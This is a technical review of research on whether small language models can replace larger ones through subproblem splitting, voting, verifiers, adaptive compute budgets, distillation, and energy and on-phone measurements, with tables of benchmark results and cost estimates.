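In *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-13B to read a solver model's first attempt at a problem and write subquestions. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward based partly on whether the final answer was correct. The solver answered the subquestions in order and then tried the original problem again.

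With a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model as the solver, accuracy on the algebra test AQuA rose from 41.6% to 54.5%. When GPT-3 wrote the subquestions itself, it scored 45.4%. Most of the gain came from training the splitter, since a version that never saw the solver's first attempt still reached 53.2%.

The same splitter raised LLaMA-13B's own score on AQuA from 17.7% to 22.0%. But guessing would score 20% because AQuA's questions have five options, so these figures are no evidence that a solver of this size could use the subquestions.

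#### Why the studies seem to disagree

Llama 2 did better on GSM8K when a stronger model broke down the problems, scoring 50.0% with GPT-4's steps and 37.5% with Llama 3 8B's. Vicuna, however, did no better with GPT-3.5's subquestions (28.1%) than with its own (28.5%). The form of the help probably explains much of this difference. A step such as "Calculate May's sales as half of April's" includes the operation, so GPT-4 was doing some of the solving as well as breaking down the problem. In an example from Wu and colleagues, publisher B pays a copy editor twice as much as publisher A does, but the subquestion asks only how much he makes per sentence from publisher B. The solver still has to find the relationship in the problem.

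*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that small models are weakest at solving. The study drew 64 solutions per MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each solution contained all the essential steps and, if so, whether the model had carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model took a valid approach on most problems, but correct execution depended much more on model size. On one problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of success depended heavily on whether it wrote "unit" or "block", which mean the same thing there.

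However, these models never had to write a plan in advance. The judge identified the approach from finished solutions, which may be why Llama 3 8B can follow sensible steps when it works alone but still write poor lists of steps for others. Qin and colleagues also expect planning to be much harder on advanced competition problems.

### How errors build up across subproblems

A chain of five dependent steps succeeds 77% of the time if each step is 95% accurate, but only 33% of the time if each step is 80% accurate. Small models are more often near the lower per-step accuracy.

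Multiplying the probabilities of solving each step can overestimate a model's accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) joins pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first is a number in the second. A model that solves 80% of the first problems and 80% of the second problems separately should solve 64% of the pairs. Most models did worse than this product, and the shortfall was larger for smaller models. The paper attributes the shortfall to distraction from the extra text and poor reasoning on the second problem.

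This also favors splitting, because separate calls could remove some of the distraction. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that when a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered every part of a question correctly, it still failed the combined question 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task.

#### Voting on each subproblem

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, stop errors from spreading by voting on every step. The program samples answers to one subproblem until some answer is k votes ahead of all the others, and only then moves on. Suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely, so the right answer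 wins with probability

w = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The vote takes k(2w − 1) / (2p − 1) samples on average. The table applies both formulas to a chain of five subproblems and shows the average number of samples for the whole chain in brackets.

| Chance of solving one subproblem | No voting | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% (5) | 99% (11) | 99.9% (17) |
| 80% | 33% (5) | 74% (15) | 93% (24) |
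| 60% | 8% (5) | 16% (19) | 27% (41) |
| 40% | 1% (5) | 0.3% (19) | 0.1% (41) |

At 80% accuracy per step, voting until one answer has a 3-vote lead uses about as much text as five complete solutions, because each sample answers only one part. At 60%, getting the chain above 90% accuracy takes a 10-vote lead and roughly 240 samples. At 40%, the wrong answer is more common, so voting makes the chain less accurate. Meyerson and colleagues likewise require steps small enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

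Their program also throws away badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, since a format error can mean that the reasoning went wrong too. A small model that often misses the format therefore needs more samples.

#### Checking each subproblem

Using a good checker takes less computation than voting. Suppose the model gets each subproblem right 80% of the time and retries until the checker passes an answer. If the checker passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, 97% of the accepted answers are right, and the chain of five subproblems succeeds 87% of the time after about seven attempts and seven checks. But small models rarely check their own work this well. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 models they tested judged solutions correctly only 46% to 65% of the time before training.

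*LM2* (Juneja and Dutta, 2024) uses separate models to split a problem, solve it and check the work. The system beat the best rival method by 8.1% on MATH. Juneja and Dutta trained the models to work together, so the gain can't be used to measure how much the checker contributed.

### How small pipelines fail

One problem is prompt length, since the most elaborate least-to-most prompts for GSM8K contain eleven worked examples and each later call also includes the earlier answers. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that on GSM8K, small models did at least as well with the question alone as with long instructions or several worked examples. Current models write out their steps without being asked, so the examples may lengthen the prompt without adding information.

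Prompts get even longer when the model writes each subquestion only after answering the previous one. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Wu and colleagues found that this method used 2.3 times as many tokens as writing all the subquestions at the start and scored lower, at 62.9% compared with 65.1%.

Subquestions can also omit a condition of the problem. In one GSM8K problem, Carla downloads a 200-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes a minute. After 40% of it, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download over. Llama 3 8B's steps called for the time to download the remaining 60% rather than the whole file, and Zephyr, the solver, answered 260 minutes. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes (McDonald and Emami give it as 180).

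Repeating the original problem in later calls gives the solver a chance to notice such a mistake, but the call needs nearly all of the problem. When Bu and colleagues showed three models half of its words, accuracy barely improved, and showing three quarters recovered only 15% to 40% of the lost accuracy. If the prompt budget allows only one repeat, it works best in the call just after the one that condenses the problem. On MATH-500, repeating it one call earlier was worse than not repeating it at all for all seven models tested.

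A wrong early answer is harder to catch when later steps use it correctly. In an example from McDonald and Emami, a candle burns from 1:00 to 5:00 and shrinks 2 centimeters an hour. Llama 2 received sound steps but counted five hours rather than four, then correctly multiplied by 2 and answered 10 centimeters instead of 8.

Training can introduce new faults. Wu and colleagues saw their trained solvers finish with the answer to a subquestion instead of the original question. Their trained splitter lost much of its ability to solve problems, scoring 6.0% on GSM8K as a solver, compared with 28.4% for Vicuna without the training. A phone would therefore need to switch between two sets of weights, or at least turn off the splitting adjustments.

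Splitting a question also cannot supply missing facts. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* describes a model that answered a question correctly when asked directly, probably through a shortcut, but failed when the question was correctly split and it had to supply the intermediate facts. In another case, the model gave a wrong date when asked directly but reached the right one through subquestions, so it had known the facts but not put them together.

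### Direct tests on small models

Very few studies have compared least-to-most prompting itself with chain of thought on models under 10 billion parameters. McDonald and Emami left it out because its chain of calls took a lot of compute. Juneja and colleagues tried it without worked examples on LLaMA-13B, where it scored 16.6% on AQuA against 17.7% for chain of thought. It scored higher than chain of thought on three of seven MATH subjects and lower on four, but every score was 5% or lower, too close to zero to separate the methods.

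The closest evidence comes from other pipelines in which one small model did every step. Each row compares the result of a single call with the result when the model split the problem itself.

| Model | Test | Problems | Single call | Own split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 200 | 73.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Synthetic MATH | 200 | 35.5% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Bamboogle | 125 | 40.0% | 38.4% |
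| Granite-4.1-8B | MATH-500 | 200 | 71.0% | 65.5% |

Splitting the problem lowered accuracy every time, though the Mistral gap is only two questions. The Granite result comes from Bu and colleagues, whose pipeline made the same four calls for every problem and repeated the problem in each. Across all their models, which go up to 24 billion parameters, pipelines of this kind scored 12.0 points lower than a single call on average and beat it in 17 of 104 comparisons. These results give reason to doubt that small models split problems well, but they don't show whether least-to-most prompting helps small models, because none of the tests included the worked examples of splitting that the method relies on. The 2022 results don't settle that question either, because they come from 175-billion-parameter models.

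Small models are more likely to succeed when they don't have to split the problem into steps themselves. Meyerson and colleagues tested their voting method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The rules define each step, and 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. Their system made every move correctly using what they describe as relatively small models without long reasoning, though not necessarily models under 10 billion parameters. In a word problem the steps aren't given, so the model has to find them itself or get them from a larger model.

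## Whether extra computation lets a small model replace a larger one

Several papers report that a small model with extra computation beats a much larger one. These results depend on the test, how much a verifier helped the small model, how many attempts the larger model got, and what computation the researchers counted.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, using 500 MATH problems. In some experiments the smaller model was trained further to revise its answers, and in others a process verifier guided its search. The larger model gave one greedy answer per problem. At equal total computation, the smaller model often did better on problems that it already solved fairly often. No method made much progress on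 the hardest fifth of the problems, because there were few right answers for a search or a verifier to find.

### What equal computation means

Snell and colleagues counted training as well as answering. They estimated training computation as 6 operations per parameter per training token, and answering as 2 operations per parameter per token written. A model with M times as many parameters needs M times as much of both. A small model with the same total budget can therefore multiply its answering computation by

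M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model writes over its whole service life divided by the number it trained on. The first term matches the larger model's answering cost, and the second spends what the small model saved in training. For M = 14, the formula gives these budgets:

| R | Typical use | Answers the small model can write for each one by the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Little use after training | 258 |
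| 0.79 | Moderate use | 63 |
| 22 | A busy public service | 16 |

With the two larger budgets, the small model with extra computation usually beat the larger model on easy and medium problems. At 16 answers, the small model still led on easy problems, but the larger model was better on hard ones. Someone choosing between two already trained models saves nothing on training, so the relevant budget is 14 answers, slightly fewer than in the bottom row.

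### Choosing the method and budget for each problem

The small model's results also depended on using different methods for different problems. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per problem, sorted the problems into five groups by the share of correct answers, and picked the best method for each group. To avoid favoring methods that did well by chance, they chose the methods on one half of the problems, measured accuracy on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

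In "Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters", verifier-guided beam search worked better than best-of-N on fairly hard problems. On easy problems, its accuracy fell as the compute budget grew, which the paper attributes to the search exploiting the verifier's mistakes. Repeatedly revising one answer worked well on easy problems, but hard problems needed a mix of fresh attempts and revisions. The reviser also turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones, so the program had to choose among all the versions instead of keeping the last.

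Matching the method to the difficulty of the question gave about the same accuracy as best-of-N with up to four times less computation, for example 16 samples instead of 64. That saving excludes the 2,048 samples used to measure difficulty, which is eight times the largest budget tested. The paper notes this omission and describes its result as a first demonstration of what good allocation could achieve.

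Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to predict cheaply how many samples each problem deserves. They set a price λ per sample and gave each problem the number of votes b that maximizes

accuracy with b votes − λb

Suppose the score for a problem is the model's accuracy on it minus λ times the number of samples, with λ set to 0.02. A problem that the model solves 95% of the time with one sample and 99% with eight scores 0.93 at one sample and 0.83 at eight, so it gets one. A problem that goes from 60% to 90% scores 0.58 and 0.74, so it gets eight. A problem that the model almost never solves gets one, because more votes would be wasted. Raising λ lowers the average number of samples, so a program can search for the value that fits the compute budget.

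These accuracies are unknown for a new problem, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the right number of samples from features such as the question's length and a rough measure of the model's uncertainty. With an average budget of three samples per problem, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 49.1% when every problem got the same number of samples.

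Much of this gap comes from a weak baseline. The allowed numbers of votes were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a uniform budget of three was rounded down to two. Two votes either agree or tie, so they do no better than one answer. Assigning budgets at random, with an average of three samples, already scored 51.5%. The remaining gain of 3.9 points is useful, particularly since the classifier used only 2.6 samples on average. However, the set had only 200 problems, and the classifier trained on 80% of them.

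### A 1-billion-parameter model against a 405-billion-parameter one

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* makes the best-known claim about small models. Liu and colleagues used process verifiers to guide or select the small models' answers, while the larger models each gave a single answer.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | One answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Verifier, usual budgets | 66.2% | 16.7% |
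| Llama-3.2-1B | Verifier, 512 samples | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Verifier, usual budgets | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | One answer | 74.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Verifier, usual budgets | 76.4% | 10.0% |

The 1-billion-parameter model solved four more of the 500 problems in MATH-500 than the 405-billion-parameter model did. On AIME24, it solved three problems and the larger model solved seven. Doubling the smaller model's budget to 512 samples raised its MATH-500 score by 6 points and lowered its AIME24 score by two problems, although a drop that small could be due to chance.

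The evidence is stronger for the 3-billion-parameter model, which was ahead on both tests. However, it led by only two problems on AIME24, and its MATH-500 score is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists 78.2%, or 13 more problems solved, for what appears to be the same setup.

The comparison also allowed the 405-billion-parameter model only one attempt. Voting removed between 18% and 36% of the errors made by the ten models Liu and colleagues tested it on. If it did the same for Llama-3.1-405B, that model would score between 76% and 82% on MATH-500, well ahead of the 1-billion-parameter model and at least level with the 3-billion-parameter one. Voting would also take many times as much computation, so the original comparison is reasonable for someone who can run the large model only once, but it does not show that the small model is as capable.

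Liu and colleagues also seem to have chosen each small model's method on the test problems themselves, whereas Snell and colleagues used separate problems for choosing and testing. Liu and colleagues had seven verifiers and three ways to use them, which gave 21 combinations before counting budgets. If all 21 were equally good and their results independent, luck alone would make the best one look nearly 4 points better on MATH-500 than it really was. The effect of luck is smaller in practice because every combination faced the same problems, but the headline lead was only 0.8 points.

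### How much of the work the verifier does

Qwen2.5-7B needed a 72-billion-parameter verifier to score 91.0% on MATH-500. A computer that can hold that verifier could instead run Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 83.8% with one answer and 87.2% with a vote over several answers. The small model and its verifier are more accurate together, but they need more memory than the large model alone.

With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, the same generator scored 88.0%. This is better evidence that small models can replace a larger one, because the generator and verifier together have about a fifth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B. They scored 4 points higher than the larger model did with a single answer and about the same as it did with voting.

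#### The computation that the comparison leaves out

Liu and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter model used 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations when answering and the 405-billion-parameter model used 4.25 × 10¹⁷, so the small model appears to need about a quarter fewer operations. They used the formula from Snell and colleagues, which multiplies the generator's parameters by the tokens it writes. If the totals cover the 500 MATH problems, the small model wrote about 100,000 tokens per problem and the large one about 1,000.

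The formula leaves out the verifier, which has to read the generator's output. If it reads each token once, a 7-billion-parameter verifier adds 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the small system uses about 2.4 times as much computation as the large model. With a 72-billion-parameter verifier, the small system would use about 18 times as much.

The comparison between a 7-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek-R1 appears to overstate DeepSeek-R1's computation. The reported figure for the small model is 8.15 × 10¹⁷, about a fifth of the 4.03 × 10¹⁸ reported for DeepSeek-R1. That estimate seems to count all 671 billion of DeepSeek-R1's parameters, but the model uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Counting only the active parameters would cut its figure to about 2.2 × 10¹⁷, roughly a quarter of the small model's.

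Comparisons often leave the verifier's computation out of the budget. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang and colleagues list eleven earlier comparisons. Seven of them used a model to judge or select answers, and only two of those seven counted that model's computation.

A rough price comparison favors the large model. At Vals AI's listed prices for Llama 3.1, 100,000 tokens from the 8-billion-parameter version cost about 1.8 cents, and 1,000 tokens from the largest version cost about 0.35 cents. If a 3-billion-parameter model were priced in proportion to its size, using 100,000 of its tokens per problem would still cost about twice as much as using 1,000 from the large model, not counting the verifier.

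### Training a small model to reason at length

Spending computation on training can work better than spending it on search. The next table compares the two approaches on 7-billion-parameter models, using figures from Liu and colleagues.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one answer | 76.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search with a 7-billion-parameter verifier | 88.0% | 33.3% |
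| Qwen2.5-7B, search with a 72-billion-parameter verifier | 91.0% | 36.7% |
| Five models with other reasoning training, one answer | 77.2% to 83.6% | 23.3% to 33.3% |
| Qwen 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one answer | 92.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a verifier | 95.2% | 83.3% |

The distilled model was trained on 800,000 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 generated. With one answer per problem, it solved 19 of the 30 AIME24 problems, while the ordinary model with search and the largest verifier solved 11. The gap of eight problems is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. On MATH-500, their scores are within 1.4 points of each other.

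Search did beat or match the five models in the fourth row, which developers had trained with reinforcement learning or on solutions found by search. Those are early reasoning models, and training has improved a lot since. For example, Xu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter VibeThinker scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, within a point of Claude Opus 4.5.

Distillation also reduces the computation needed to answer each question. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averages about 4,900 tokens per MATH-500 answer, a twentieth of what the search with the 3-billion-parameter model seems to have used. Whoever trains the model has to produce the 800,000 solutions only once.

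#### Adding samples to a long-reasoning model

The two kinds of computation can be combined. With a verifier, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved 25 AIME24 problems instead of 19, one more than DeepSeek-R1 solved with a single answer. On MATH-500 it gained 2.8 points to reach 95.2%, still below DeepSeek-R1's 97.3%. This fits the earlier results on voting, in which models gain most where they often succeed but still make many mistakes.

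Newer small models still gain from more samples on hard competition problems. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, with 16, 32 and 64 samples per problem. Its method, STEP, uses the model's internal state to judge partial solutions and drops the weak ones. On a 2025 problem set from HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 70% accuracy with STEP and 65% with plain voting, and STEP took about 40% of the time. On AIME 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 85% with STEP, about the same as with plain voting, again in about 40% of the time.

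On a phone that runs at 56 tokens per second, generating 64 answers as long as Qwen3-1.7B's on competition problems would take more than four hours if done one after another. Even a 60% reduction would leave more than an hour and a half.

The best way to use samples also differs between models. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared choosing the shortest solution, voting and beam search on ordinary and long-reasoning models, and found that no strategy was best for all of them. The long-reasoning models fell into two groups, which differed in how solution quality varied with solution length and problem difficulty.

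### Tests that depend on knowledge

Most of these successes are on mathematics. On questions that need stored facts, extra samples do much less to close the gap with a larger model. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). The 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% with a single chain of thought. The 8-billion-parameter model stayed below 53% with every method they tried, including voting, self-correction and debate among copies of the model, even when its estimated running time exceeded the large model's. Both models had weights rounded to 4 bits, which may have hurt the small one more.

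The most accurate method tested was mixture-of-agents, in which five copies of a model answer, read one another's answers and write new ones, before a final model combines the results. With 8-billion-parameter models writing the answers, using a 70-billion-parameter final model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 51.2% to 52.9%. With the sizes reversed, accuracy was 69.6%. The larger final model helped little when the smaller model wrote the answers, probably because few of those answers were correct.

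Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, measured the electricity used for questions of this kind. They compared Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. These are the results for computer science, with energy relative to one direct answer from the small model:

| Method | Accuracy | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, direct answer | 38% | 1 |
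| 1 billion, voting | 39% | 2.2 |
| 1 billion, chain of thought | 43% | 140 |
| 8 billion, direct answer | 56% | 1.4 |

The larger model was much more accurate and used less energy than the small model with voting. The direct answers were only one letter long, which is why a chain of thought of up to 512 tokens uses so much more energy by comparison. On the mathematics questions, a chain of thought nearly quadrupled the small model's accuracy, but the 8-billion-parameter model's direct answers were even more accurate.

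### Energy on mathematics

The energy comparison changes when the small model reasons at length and the test is mathematical. In *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025) measured the power drawn by data-center processors running Qwen2.5 models and versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 83.2% on MATH-500 using 135 watt-hours, while the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% using 425.

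The larger model's score is suspiciously low, because Liu and colleagues measured 82.4% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size with one answer. Its answers in the energy study clustered around 200 tokens, so the setup may have cut its reasoning short or used a version not trained to follow instructions. A properly prompted 32-billion-parameter model would probably match the distilled one, but it would write longer answers and use more energy, so the small model would still be more energy-efficient.

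Jin and colleagues found that voting over five samples used 2.6 times as much energy as generating one on the mathematics tests, with little gain in accuracy. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model used 97 times as much energy as the ordinary version because its outputs were much longer. On the common-sense tests, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

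### Memory traffic

Counting operations alone favors small models. While a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token in a key-value cache and reads the cache again for each new token. The total amount it reads grows with the square of the answer's length. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, added these reads to the cost of the arithmetic:

cost = 2NPL + (computation on the cache) + I × (reads from the cache)

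N is the number of samples, P the number of parameters and L the length of each answer. I is the number of operations the processor could perform in the time it takes to read one value from memory. For long answers, the processor makes roughly N × L² × D memory reads per problem, where D is the cache size per token.

Small models have large key-value caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B's weights take 1.2 gigabytes, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes another 3.5. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters, and its cache for the same text takes only 8 gigabytes. For long answers, a small model therefore saves much less memory than its parameter count suggests.

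With this cost included, the researchers found that up to about 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger Qwen3 model was better than drawing more samples or allowing longer answers from a smaller one. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was about 7 billion. This was true even though the comparison of sample counts assumed perfect selection, counting a problem as solved if any sample was right.

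These figures assume data-center processors that serve many requests at once, so that the requests share the work of loading the model's weights. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* that the setting that needs the least computation is not always best for response time or cost per token. The comparison also changes on a phone, where the larger model may not fit in memory.

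### Measurements on phones

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran small models on the neural processing units of three Android phones. These chips multiply matrices in blocks of 32 rows. A model that writes one answer uses only one of those rows at each step. Writing several samples in parallel uses more of them, so the extra matrix work takes almost no additional time.

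Generating samples in parallel still added some time, because other parts of the calculation slowed down. At 16 samples, computing the scores for possible next tokens took about half of the time. The researchers had to leave this step on the CPU for lack of address space.

Generating eight samples with Qwen2.5-1.5B used less energy than generating one with Qwen2.5-3B, at similar accuracy on mathematics. In best-of-N tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model could outperform a single answer from the 3-billion-parameter model, and the 3-billion-parameter model could outperform a single answer from the 7-billion-parameter model. The phone drew less than 5 watts in all cases.

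The figures for computation cover only the generator, and the comparison of response times leaves out the separate 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that chose the answers. The verifier also takes memory. The 1.5-billion-parameter generator needed about 1.3 gigabytes and the 3-billion-parameter one about 2.4, so a generator and verifier of 1.5 billion parameters each would need about as much as the larger generator, unless the phone loads them in turn. Choosing answers by vote would avoid the need for a verifier but would probably improve accuracy less.

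The oldest of the three phones could not run models with 3 billion parameters or more because of a limit on its chip's address space, so the choice there was between generating one answer with a small model and generating several.

### Paying for every call

For someone who rents the models, the price combines all of these costs. Yang and colleagues gave five low-priced long-reasoning models extra attempts and compared them with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5. None of the five is small in the sense used here, but the comparison counted the price of every call, including those in which a model judged its own answers.

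The strongest of the five on mathematics was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These are its results on 60 competition problems:

| Model and method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, vote among three | 50 | $0.144 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three answers and its own choice | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

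With three answers, the cheaper model cost more than Opus and solved fewer problems. DeepSeek charges about half as much at off-peak times, which lowers the cost of the two three-answer options to $0.072 and $0.088. Both are then cheaper than Opus, but Opus still solves at least five more problems.

On 100 programming problems, Flash solved 99 with a single answer to each, at a cost of $0.013 per problem. Opus cost $0.028 per problem and solved 93, or 99 after the researchers installed a software library that its programs needed. Flash could therefore replace Opus on these problems without any extra computation. Generating three answers and choosing one lowered Flash's score to 96.
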